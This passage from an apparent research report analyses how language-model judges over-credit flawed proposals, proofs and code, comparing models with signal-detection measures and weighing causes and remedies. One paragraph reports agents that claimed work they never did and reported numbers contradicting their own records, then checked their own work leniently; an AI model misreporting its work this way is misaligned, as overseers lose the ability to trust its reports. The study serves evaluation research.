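The 122B model accepted flawed proposals 7.4 percentage points less often than the 35B model, and with 458 flawed proposals that difference is probably real. But the three larger models have similar d′ values, with differences small enough to be chance. Most of the improvement in discrimination therefore came between 2B and 27B, and further increases in size added little or nothing.

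Total size may also be the wrong measure. The full names of the two largest models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, indicate that they use only about 3 billion and 10 billion of their parameters for each word, while the 27B model uses all of its parameters. d′ rises at each step when the models are ranked by parameters in use (2B, 35B, 122B, 27B). This ordering makes the dip at 35B less surprising, but four points with overlapping intervals can't establish a pattern. The false-accept rate doesn't follow either ranking.

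Under the strict prompt, all six models rejected most of the sound proposals. The share they accepted ranged from 1.4% for the 4B model to 32.4% for the 27B model, with the 122B model at 16.8%. A prompt tuned on a small model may therefore set a quite different threshold on a larger one from the same family.

All of this evidence comes from one model family and one kind of work. Small judges are also lenient on questions with checkable answers. The three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026) were Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and about 60–65% of their errors were acceptances of a wrong answer.

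### Newer models

SoundnessBench also tests older and newer models from the same companies. The next table gives their results on the full set of proposals under the standard prompt, with d′ and c again calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 94.5% | 0.69 | −1.94 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 76.6% | 49.3% | 0.74 | −0.35 |
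| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 35.4% | 1.04 | −0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 86.2% | 1.06 | −1.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.1% | 74.0% | 1.12 | −1.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.8% | 62.8% | 1.30 | −0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 1.33 | −1.24 |

The newer OpenAI and Google models accepted fewer flawed proposals than the older ones. The same was true under the experts' labels, where the false-accept rate fell from 88.0% for GPT-4o to 26.6% for GPT-5.4, and from 75.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

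Most of the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 came from a stricter threshold. A judge with GPT-4o's discrimination (d′) and GPT-5.4's threshold would accept about 42% of the flawed proposals, while one with GPT-5.4's discrimination and GPT-4o's threshold would accept about 92%. The rise in d′ is less certain than the change in threshold, because GPT-4o accepted nearly everything and d′ is imprecise at such extreme rates. Google's newer model has almost the same d′ as its older one, so the change there is also mostly in the threshold.

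A stricter threshold helps someone who needs fewer false acceptances, but it also means rejecting more sound proposals. GPT-5.4 rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals, while GPT-4o rejected about 1%.

A low false-accept rate is a poor guide to which judge is the most discerning, as the Claude models show. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted twice as many flawed proposals as GPT-5.4, yet its d′ is higher. That comparison isn't quite fair, because unequal spreads can distort d′ when two judges have such different thresholds. The strict prompt allows a better comparison because it brought Opus 4.6 close to a neutral threshold (c ≈ +0.08). There, Opus 4.6 accepted 66.4% of the sound proposals and 27.8% of the flawed ones, for a d′ of about 1.01, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 1.04 under the standard prompt. The two models seem about equally good at telling the proposals apart, and the large gap between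 their false-accept rates comes from their different default thresholds.

The larger, more expensive model in a company's range isn't consistently the stricter judge either. Opus 4.6's acceptance rate for flawed proposals was 9 points higher than that of the smaller Sonnet 4.6, with nearly the same d′. GPT-5.4's rate was 14 points lower than GPT-5.4-mini's, and its d′ was higher.

Comparing generations shows how replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 would have changed the results on this task, but not whether greater capability caused the change. Between generations, a company may also have changed the training data, the post-training and the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, and it may have tried to make the model less agreeable. The comparison also covers only two pairs of generations, and the change was much smaller in one pair than in the other.

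Results on agents' work show the same trend, but less consistently. As a judge in Sun and colleagues' tests of computer-use agents, GPT-4o accepted far more of the failed runs than GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 was slightly more lenient than GPT-5.2, which was an improvement because GPT-5.2 had been too strict with successful runs.

### Whether a model's leniency carries over to other tasks

A model's leniency seems to depend on the task, so measuring it once isn't enough to choose a judge. On research proposals, the Claude and Gemini models were far more lenient than GPT-5.4. But in *Legal Research Bench* (2026), where judges mark research agents' answers against a rubric one item at a time, the Claude and Gemini judges wrongly rejected more than three items for each one they wrongly accepted, compared with about 1.3 for GPT-5.4.

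Judged by its error rates, GPT-5.4 was slightly lenient, with a false-accept rate about 1.6 times its false-reject rate. The same ratio was about 0.65 for the Claude and Gemini judges, which makes them strict. The paper describes GPT-5.4 as mildly strict because it passed 66.3% of items, while the expert majority passed 67.7%. But that comparison reflects counts of errors, which depend on the mix of work. About two thirds of these items deserved to pass, so GPT-5.4 had more chances to reject wrongly than to accept wrongly.

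The two tasks differ in many ways, and the difference in rubrics is probably important. Asking whether an answer cites a particular rule, for example, leaves less room for generous grading than asking whether a whole plan is rigorous.

Stronger models have an advantage in ordinary exam marking. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested models on two computer-science exams. With a neutral prompt and no tuning, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 came at least as close to the human grades as the study's benchmark for human graders. Open models needed light fine-tuning on the exam's own grades to reach that benchmark. But the models ranked differently on the two exams, and the paper recommends checking a grader on the exam it will grade.

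Capability also seems to matter less when the judge has a correct solution to compare with, perhaps because it doesn't have to solve the problem itself. Grayzel found that when all the judges had a correct solution to competition problems, the best inexpensive open models matched frontier judges on pass-or-fail agreement at 1–10% of the cost. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge in the QEDBench study, accepted 38% of flawed university-level proofs.

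### Judges that are better at solving the problems

A model that can solve a problem seems likely to be better at marking other people's solutions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, along with the concern that models favour their own answers. Earlier studies had found that stronger models do this more, which could be a bias or could be because their answers are better.

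To separate the two, the study used questions whose answers a program can check: competition mathematics (MATH500), multiple-choice questions about facts (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters acted as judges. Each judge compared its own answer with an answer from one of seven other models, without being told which model had written which, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and if it chose a different answer each time, the result counted as a tie.

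In the informative pairs, those with exactly one correct answer, models that solved more of the problems also chose the correct answer more often. The correlation between accuracy at solving and accuracy at judging was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for programming. When strong models chose their own answer in these pairs, that answer was usually correct. For Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, it was correct 96.6% of the time.

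Chen and colleagues conclude that most of this self-preference is legitimate and that better solvers are generally better judges. Their figures support the first conclusion, but the second has weaker support because every judge compared its own answer with another model's. Suppose the judge's own answer is the correct one in 90 of 100 such pairs. A judge that always chose itself, without reading either answer, would be 90% accurate, and a better solver that did the same would score even higher.

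When Qwen2.5-72B had written the wrong answer and the other model the right one, it still chose its own 86% of the time on mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Across all the informative pairs on mathematics, it chose correctly 96.6% of the time. Together with the 86% figure, this implies that its own answer was correct in at least about 96% of those pairs, so it would have scored about as well by always choosing its own answer. The estimate is approximate because Chen and colleagues average over the seven competing models. A better test of marking ability would ask each judge to compare two answers that other models had written.

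The 86% figure matters more for over-crediting. Among the judges, stronger solvers were more likely to stand by their own wrong answers, most clearly on mathematics and factual questions. Part of this may be a selection effect. A strong model gets only the harder problems wrong, and its mistakes on them are likely to be more convincing than a weak model's mistakes on easy ones. Chen and colleagues interpret the result as overconfidence, but their data don't rule out either explanation.

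A strong judge can still do less harm overall, because its own answers are wrong less often. Suppose a weak judge's own answer is the wrong one in 40 of 100 pairs, and it prefers that answer in half of them. A strong judge's answer is the wrong one in only 5 pairs, but it prefers that answer 86% of the time. The weak judge then makes 20 bad choices of this kind and the strong one makes about 4. All the inputs except the 86% are invented, but they show how a judge can become more reliable on average even as it becomes less reliable on the problems it can't solve.

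The danger in using a model to mark exams is that a student will make a mistake the model would also have made. If a model would itself answer that gravity stops at 400 kilometres, it will find nothing wrong with the astronaut answer from the start of this report. Having the model answer the exam questions first, and checking its answers, would show where this is likely to happen. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar check before using a model as a judge in a new area, and suggest concentrating human review on the kinds of problem the model gets wrong.

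Chen and colleagues found that, on mathematics and factual questions, judges that reasoned step by step before giving a verdict preferred their own wrong answers less often than judges that gave only a verdict. Versions of the models trained to reason at length did so even less, though the tendency didn't disappear. Most of the results above come from judges that gave a verdict with no reasoning, so they probably overstate the problem for current models, which usually reason first. Reasoning may also have less room to improve more capable judges, since Sun and colleagues found that explicit reasoning helped weaker judges but did little for frontier models.

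The judges in this study date from 2024 and early 2025. Some evidence on newer models concerns a narrower kind of self-preference. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether its models rate a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. The effect was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. It was clearer in the older Haiku 4.5, with Sonnet 4.6 in between. But a judge that ignores the author's name can still miss mistakes it would have made itself.

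### Other biases in stronger judges

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (July 2026) audited models for two judging faults that don't depend on who wrote the answer. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges, they swapped the order of the two answers and counted how often the verdict changed. They also added harmless padding to see whether it affected the choice.

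Stronger judges did better on both tests. When the order changed, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict in 32.0% of cases, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models, which are therefore still far from unbiased. On the measure of bias from padding, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.547 and the MiniMax models scored about 0.13.

Across the eight judges, accuracy and sensitivity to order had a correlation of −0.96. This is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the eight judges come from only two model families. Part of the correlation is also arithmetic, because a judge that reverses its verdict when the order changes must be wrong in one of the two orders.

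Yang and colleagues also found that an upgrade often made no detectable difference to accuracy. Only two of their 18 comparisons between neighbouring models were significant after correction for the number of tests. Both compared the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on different datasets. None of the MiniMax releases was a clear improvement on the one before it. On PandaLM, a broader set of human preferences, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right 76.9% of the time and the smallest Qwen3 model 77.9%.

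This resembles the pattern in SoundnessBench, where most of the gain from size also came among the smaller models. But the audit measured neither false acceptance nor inflated scores. In most of its tests, the judge chose the better of two answers, which doesn't show whether it is too lenient towards both. Less bias towards padding should remove one cause of over-crediting, but a judge could become unaffected by length and order and still accept most flawed work.

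### Stronger models also make subtler mistakes

All the comparisons so far keep the work fixed and change the judge. In practice, the models that produce the work improve too, and their remaining mistakes may become harder to find.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) offers some evidence of this from programming. In one common form of training, a model earns a reward when its code passes a set of automatic tests. If the tests are incomplete, some wrong programs pass. In the study, three language models read such programs to see whether they could recognise the faults. All three did well when a small model with 1.5 billion parameters had written the programs. Two frontier models did much worse on wrong programs of the kind they produce themselves, scoring between 0.592 and 0.639, only a little above chance. GPT-5.6 did better than that in a single session, but still far worse than any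 of the three did on the small model's mistakes. It had also already seen some of the code, which may have given it an advantage.

The paper limits this result to two authors and one test. If it holds more widely, a judge's false-accept rate could rise over time even though the judge hasn't changed. A rate measured on last year's students or models would then be too low for the work now coming in. Upgrading the judge and the author together, which happens automatically when a model checks its own work, might also not increase the share of mistakes caught.

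### Models released since summer 2026

As of early October 2026, we had found no published false-accept rate for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The newest judges in the studies above with separate rates for sound and flawed work are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both from the tests of computer-use agents. The newest models in SoundnessBench are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, collected attempts at unpublished research problems in number theory and had three other models of the latest generation judge them: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Experts and the models each rated the 137 written proofs, and the computer code that came with 120 of the submissions, as correct, partial or having major issues.

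Without the study's own checking procedure, 7.1% of the three models' verdicts called a proof correct when the experts had not. The false-accept rate is this figure divided by the share of proofs that were flawed, which we can narrow down from the published agreement figures. The experts chose among three verdicts, and their most common one covered 39.4% of the proofs, so between 21% and 39% of the proofs must have been correct. The false-accept rate was therefore between about 9% and 12%.

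The judges were much more lenient about code. They wrongly called it correct in 23.6% of all verdicts, which by the same reasoning means a false-accept rate between 24% and 52%. They agreed with the experts on 54.2% of the code, the same rate a judge would get by always giving the experts' most common verdict.

The rate for proofs is far below the 38% for GPT-5.2 Pro on university-level proofs, but the newer models may not be the reason. A judge in this study could call a doubtful proof partial, whereas a pass-or-fail test would have forced a choice. The experts also read summaries and lists of possible problems from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before giving their verdicts, so their labels may be closer to a model's verdict. Sorani and colleagues also pool the three judges in these figures, so a strict judge could be offsetting a lenient one.

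Agents built on the newest models also seem too easily satisfied with their own work. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents by asking them to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, with scientists setting the conditions each follow-up had to meet. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it, up to five times, and asked it to check whether its submission was complete. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions. An automated check found integrity problems in 114 of them, most often claims about work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records. The paper lists lenient checking of their own work among the agents' recurring weaknesses.

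GPT-6 Astra passed that integrity check on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge that applied the scientists' conditions. Its lead may reflect more honest papers, or some of it may come from mistakes that it made as an author and then missed as a judge.

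## Why models over-credit

Researchers have proposed several causes of over-crediting, and more than one may be right. Each would make leniency vary in a different way with the model, the question and whose work is being graded, so existing experiments can narrow the list.

### Training to be agreeable

Post-training rewards answers that people like, and people tend to like encouragement. If this makes models lenient, a model should accept more flawed work after post-training than before.

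The largest comparison of this kind is about forecasts, not grades. It comes from OptimismBench (July 2026), in which Cho and Koshiyama asked for the chances of success and failure in 60 situations from areas such as business, health and study. They combine each pair of estimates into a score:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Suppose a model gives a student a 70% chance of passing and a 45% chance of failing. The second estimate implies a 55% chance of passing, so the Skew is 70 − 55 = +15. The paper treats a positive Skew as optimism and a negative one as pessimism.

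I don't think the score supports those labels. It equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two estimates doesn't change it. A model that gave the student a 45% chance of passing and a 70% chance of failing would also get +15. The startup from the beginning of this report, with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, gets −15, which counts as pessimism. A model that gave every venture a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would get zero, however many of them failed.

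The Skew measures whether a model gives high or low numbers regardless of which outcome the question is about. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge this for GPT-5.4-mini, whose estimates averaged about 57% for success and 56% for failure. They attribute its Skew of +13.1 to the model inflating both estimates, not to optimism.

Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive Skew, from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). When a scenario stated the probability outright, all the models repeated it and the Skew was zero.

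The paper also compares 11 base models with their post-trained versions:

| Model | Skew, base | Skew, post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
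| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the Skew of all five Qwen models and raised that of all four Llama models. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that the difference arises because Meta's training rewards helpfulness while Alibaba's gives more weight to truthfulness. Some of the base-model figures are less reliable because the two larger Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11%.

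### Base and post-trained models as graders

Ho and colleagues directly compared the base and post-trained versions of only one model, Qwen3.5-35B, on grading research proposals. Under the standard prompt, the base version accepted 81.0% of the flawed proposals and 92.5% of the sound ones, while the post-trained version accepted 80.8% and 92.8%. With 458 flawed proposals, the test could have missed a difference of up to about five percentage points, but not a large one.

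They conclude that instruction tuning is unlikely to be the only source of the leniency, which may originate earlier in training. That seems right for this model. But Qwen is also the family in which post-training lowered the Skew every time, so it may be a poor choice for studying how training makes models agreeable. A Llama pair would be a better test.

The base model may not be a clean comparison either, because it has probably seen a lot of instruction-like text in pretraining. Its strong reaction to the strict prompt suggests this. Its acceptance rate fell to 1.3% for flawed proposals and 3.4% for sound ones, while the post-trained version still accepted 10.7% and 17.2%. The same result somewhat supports the agreeableness theory, since the post-trained version was harder to make strict. Ho and colleagues interpret that resistance as modest robustness to pressure from the prompt.

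*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) gives stronger evidence that post-training contributes to over-crediting. The study tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each in a base and a post-trained version. For each multiple-choice question from MMLU, the researchers presented the four options in turn as the answer and asked the model how likely each was to be correct. This is close to grading, because the model assesses an answer it is given.

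The researchers measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of answers that are correct. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, post-training raised the average error from about 39 points to 55. These figures are from before the researchers added the chat format that assistants normally use. The error rose in all six models with all three methods of measuring confidence. Calibration error doesn't distinguish too much confidence from too little, but the direction here is fairly clear. Only one option in four is correct, so a model with no confidence in any option would have an error of 25 points. An error of 55 has to come largely from too much confidence in wrong answers.

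Post-training may contribute to overconfidence because its reward models favour confident answers whether or not they are correct, as Leng found in work cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. However, the base models already had an error of 39 points, so much of the overconfidence was there before post-training.

### Whether forecasting and grading share a bias

Across the seven models in both OptimismBench and SoundnessBench, the correlation between a model's Skew in forecasting and the share of flawed proposals it accepts is about −0.05. The correlation should be positive if one general optimism affected both forecasts and grades. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4-mini have the same Skew, +13.1, but under the standard prompt Llama accepted 98.0% of the flawed proposals and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 49.3%.

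Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, since the 95% interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.73. The Skew is also a doubtful measure of optimism, so a better forecasting test might still find a link.

The Skew also changes between questions about the same scenario. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked how significant the opportunities and the risks were. Every model's score was positive, from +16 to +42. When they asked how strongly the model would recommend acting and not acting, six of the seven scores were negative, between −13 and −69. Cho and Koshiyama describe the first result as favouring opportunities and the second as caution. A simpler explanation is that the models rated both opportunities and risks highly and recommended neither course strongly, which is possible because neither pair of ratings has to add up to 100.

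A grading version of the test would be easy to run. The examiner would ask the judge for the probability that an answer is correct and, in a separate conversation, for the probability that it contains a serious error. If the two probabilities add up to well over 100%, the judge tends to agree with whatever the question proposes, and rewording the question might change its verdicts. If they add up to 100% and the judge still accepts flawed work, the leniency has another source.

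### Learning mostly from correct work

Textbooks, published proofs and worked solutions are mostly right. A model trained to continue such text might be biased toward treating the next line as right too, and might give a student's wrong line too little scrutiny. If so, base models should be lenient before any post-training, as Qwen3.5-35B was. But that result doesn't show that correct training text is the cause.

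Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) offer this explanation for a related finding in *Foundational ASSIST*. Their dataset has 1.7 million answers that 5,000 school students gave to mathematics problems. Four open models read at least 50 of a student's previous questions and answers, then predicted whether the student would get the next question right and what they would write. The models never saw the answer they were predicting, so this tests prediction, not grading.

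All four models predicted success more accurately than failure. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap, with 85.4% accuracy when the student succeeded and 12.6% when the student failed. It therefore predicted success for 87.4% of the students who failed, at least as often as for those who succeeded, so it overpredicted success and didn't distinguish between the two groups. Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct was nearly even, with 56.5% accuracy for successes and 51.0% for failures.

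The models also predicted the exact text of a student's answer far more often when it was correct (50% to 73% of the time) than when it was wrong (4% to 14%). The comparison is unfair, because a model can predict a correct answer by solving the problem, whereas there are many possible wrong answers.

Worden and colleagues say only that the bias may come from pretraining on correct reasoning. Their experiment can't test this, because all four models had been post-trained and it didn't vary how much incorrect work they had learned from. The large difference between Llama and Qwen also suggests that the strength of the bias depends on something other than general exposure to correct text.

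Models may also over-credit because they expect students to succeed. Students in the full dataset got 61.5% of the questions right, and on ordinary schoolwork a model that can't tell which students will fail would be right most often by always predicting success. The researchers chose test questions with a nearly even split between right and wrong answers, so the same strategy would over-credit students on the test.

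The same reasoning applies to grading. Under the equal-spread assumption of signal detection theory, the threshold that produces the most correct verdicts is:

best c = ln(share of flawed work ÷ share of sound work) ÷ d′

When most work is sound, the threshold that gets the most verdicts right is negative, and dividing by a small d′ makes it more negative. A judge that can barely recognise flaws therefore does best by accepting nearly everything. In SoundnessBench, 58% of the proposals were sound and Qwen3.5-35B had a d′ of 0.59, so its best threshold was about −0.57. At that threshold it would still accept about 61% of the flawed proposals. Its actual threshold was −1.17, which would be best if about two thirds of the proposals were sound.

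So a judge with no tendency to please could still accept most flawed work, only because it distinguishes poorly between sound and flawed work and its threshold suits slightly better work than it gets. This calculation doesn't show that models' thresholds are actually set this way. One could test the idea by telling the judge what share of the work is flawed and seeing whether its acceptance rate changes. Laubrock's results on human and AI texts suggest that it would, possibly by too much.

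### Not knowing the answer

A judge that can't solve a problem has little to judge an answer by except how it reads. It might rely on fluent writing, or on the author's own account of what they did, as judges of computer-use agents seem to. Formatting, however, had only a small effect in the QEDBench study of proofs. On this theory, false acceptances should be concentrated on questions the judge would get wrong itself, and a reference solution should help most on those questions.

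In the study by Chen and colleagues, strong models usually stood by their own wrong answers. This is the best evidence in this report for the first prediction, but self-preference could also explain it. A cleaner test would have each model mark other people's answers to questions it had already attempted, and would then compare its false-accept rate on the questions it got right with its rate on the questions it got wrong.

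*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) provides some evidence for the second prediction. A model grading competition proofs without a reference solution or a marking scheme tended to overestimate them, and the size of the gap between its grades and the experts' correlated strongly with the quality of the proof (about 0.70). The paper attributes this to the model's difficulty in judging how much progress a proof had made. This is plausible, because deciding whether half a proof deserves two or five marks out of seven requires knowing what the other half would involve. But a marking scheme also specifies how many marks to deduct, so the missing solution may not have been the only problem.

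Not knowing the answer can't explain every case. A research proposal has no solution for the judge to work out, and in both earlier examples, GPT-5.4 found at least part of the problem before it approved the proposal.

### Filling in what the author left out

The opposite conjecture is that a judge can over-credit because it is too good at the problem. A model that knows how to complete a proof might fill in a missing step without noticing and give credit for the completed version, an error this report calls silent repair. A good mathematician can do the same with a student's proof, which is why examiners often have to remind themselves to mark only what the student wrote.

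If silent repair is a cause of over-crediting, its effect should depend on the type of flaw. Stronger solvers should be better at catching false statements but more generous about omissions, because an omission is the only flaw a judge can repair by adding something. They should also be most generous on problems they can solve, whereas we would expect the opposite if the cause were not knowing the answer.

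No study in this report tests this directly, so it remains a conjecture, though a few results fit it. In the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo was far more likely to accept vague answers than wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6, judging a research proposal that lacked efficiency measurements, suggested that the measurements might be implicitly covered. But a judge could also accept such work without repairing it, because it treats the omission as unimportant.

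There is also evidence against it. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes cases in which its automatic grader was harsher than people over small slips. One solution used a valid coordinate approach but mislabelled a point. The grader could easily have corrected the label, but instead it treated all the later claims about angles and collinear points as unjustified. Human graders would have given a solution like that high partial credit.

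Experts also allow some repairs, so researchers studying silent repair have to specify which ones they allow. In their written rules for the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues told graders to pass a proof with a small computational mistake or a missing edge case that was easy to handle. But if a proof's author called a step trivial when it wasn't immediately obvious, graders had to assume the author didn't know how to derive it. A judge without the second rule could over-credit such proofs simply because nobody had told it how to treat gaps.

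A recent dataset would be a good starting point for testing whether models are more generous about gaps than about false statements. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and introduced errors that should cost a known number of marks. Some of the errors are imprecise notation or lemmas applied without justification. The dataset contains 48 solutions with grades from 0 to 7. Two human experts agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models tested agreed with the human grades, but overall agreement doesn't show how the models treated each kind of error.

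To find out, one could delete a single justification from some solutions and change a true line into a false one in others, with both flaws losing the same number of marks. Each judge would also have to solve the problems itself. The judge could be asked to restate the author's argument before marking it, and if the restatement included the deleted step, that would show the judge had supplied it.

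### Judging one's own answer

The last possible cause is that models favor answers they appear to have written. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer once in the model's own turn, as if it had just given that answer, and once in the user's message. If the models judged only the content, their confidence in the answer would be the same in both cases.

Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. On MMLU, the difference averaged 16 to 27 points across the six open models, depending on the measure of confidence, and was 8 to 22 points for GPT-5.2. The effect also appeared on school mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options. Its size varied a lot between models. When asked for a percentage, Qwen3 30B was 35 points more confident in answers presented as its own, while the difference for Llama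 3.1 70B was less than 2 points.

The researchers put every option in the model's turn, including ones the model would not have chosen, so the text's position in the conversation is enough to produce the effect. The model doesn't need to recognise its own style or repeat its own mistake. For the percentage question, however, the wording also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer".

Moving the answer to the user's message reduced the calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average. Users who want a model to check its own work can do the same by pasting the work into a new conversation. But confidence fell for right answers as well as wrong ones, so most of the benefit seems to come from a stricter threshold rather than a better ability to tell them apart.

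Models' greater confidence in their own answers can't explain why they over-credit students, whose work arrives in the user's message. The models were also overconfident in answers from the user. Only one of a question's four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 135% and 243% when the options came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own. The models therefore gave each of the user's options an average chance of between 34% and 61% of being correct, when only one in four was.

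Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast their result with sycophancy, which would make a model more confident in the user's answers. However, the user in their test only presented an answer, without claiming to have written it or to believe it. A model might react differently to a student who writes "I worked hard on this and I'm fairly sure it's right."

### Telling a missed flaw from a forgiven one

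Whatever the cause, a lenient judge's written reasons can show whether it tends to miss flaws or to note them and accept the answer anyway. A good first step is to collect flawed answers that the judge has accepted, have an expert note the main flaw in each, and compare those notes with the judge's reasons. The judge should write its reasons before its mark.

For the astronaut answer, the main flaw is the claim that gravity no longer acts at 400 kilometres. The judge's comments could take several forms:

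- It praises the explanation or never mentions gravity. The judge has probably missed the flaw.
- It criticises something else, such as the missing word "microgravity". This also counts as a miss, even though the comment sounds critical.
- It says that gravity is still strong at that height but calls this a minor inaccuracy. The judge has found the flaw and misjudged how serious it is.
- It says that the central explanation is wrong and gives four marks anyway. The judge has forgiven the flaw.

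A marking scheme that specifies how many marks to deduct for the gravity error may help a judge that underestimates it. A judge that recognises the error as serious and still gives four marks needs a different correction, because it isn't applying its own assessment.

The comments on sound answers need checking as well. Some judges produce the same criticisms for every answer, such as too few baselines or too little detail, and eventually one of these will match a real flaw. If a criticism of weak baselines appears in a judge's comments on 40% of flawed proposals and 38% of sound ones, it is almost no evidence that the judge detected a flaw.

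A judge's reasons can also be rationalisations, plausible explanations that don't describe what produced the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested for this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with a dataset of 1,000 summaries. A judge compared two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. It saw the pair without labels, with correct labels, with the labels swapped, or with an official-looking badge that carried no information. In another condition, it saw the swapped labels first and then the correct ones. The summaries never changed, so a judge that relied only on the text would give the same verdict and much the same reasons each time.

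Tapwal and colleagues report that judges rationalise substantially in response to the labels and badges. They also measure how much the explanation changes when swapping the labels doesn't change the verdict. If the reasons change to suit the label in these cases, those reasons probably didn't determine the verdict. The wording would vary somewhat on any second run, so this measure needs a repeat with the same label for comparison. The study covers choices between summaries and doesn't show how often judges rationalise when they over-credit an answer.

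Comments are better evidence that a judge noticed a flaw and forgave it than that it missed one, because the judge may be rationalising its mark. If it describes a specific flaw correctly, and doesn't make the same complaint about sound work, it must have detected the flaw in some form. If it doesn't mention the flaw, it may have missed it, or it may have settled on a high mark and left out whatever didn't fit.

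When a judge doesn't mention a flaw, it can help to run the judge again on the same answer with an added sentence that points out the flaw, such as "The answer claims that gravity doesn't act at this height." If the mark drops from four to one, the judge had probably missed the flaw. If the mark stays at four, the judge either doesn't count the flaw as an error or gives it little weight. The test needs a control because a judge may lower its mark in response to any criticism. Adding equally confident but false criticisms to some sound answers will show how much of the drop comes from agreement alone.

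## Stricter instructions, reference answers and multi-step checks

Before a judge gives its verdict, a user can reword its instructions, give it a correct answer for comparison, or split the marking into several checks. These changes are listed roughly from least to most resource-intensive, but the resources they require are a poor guide to their effects. New instructions mostly move the acceptance threshold, as does the most resource-intensive procedure in this section, which requires nine favourable verdicts. A reference answer can help the judge distinguish correct answers from flawed ones, because it provides information the judge may lack.

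### Instructions about giving credit

Strict instructions can make judges too harsh. Those used by Ho and colleagues led judges to reject most of the sound research proposals. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, the September 2026 study of two computer-science exams, shows which words cause this problem. Seventeen open-weight models and several commercial ones marked students' code from a computer-vision exam (570 students) and a machine-learning exam (1,038 students). By default, the models received the rubric and a reference solution.

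Two people had independently graded every submission. Their totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35 on the vision exam and 5.13 out of about 65 on the machine-learning exam. The study compares these differences with each model's average distance from the mean of the two human marks. This slightly favours the models, because averaging two graders' marks removes some of their noise. If the graders' errors are independent and of similar size, a third human would on average be about 2.3 marks from the mean on the vision exam, rather than 2.61. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on that exam, was 1.64 marks away.

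The neutral prompt described the model as a strict but fair teaching assistant. The strict prompt called it harsh and added two rules: award the minimum defensible score for incomplete or buggy work, and "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

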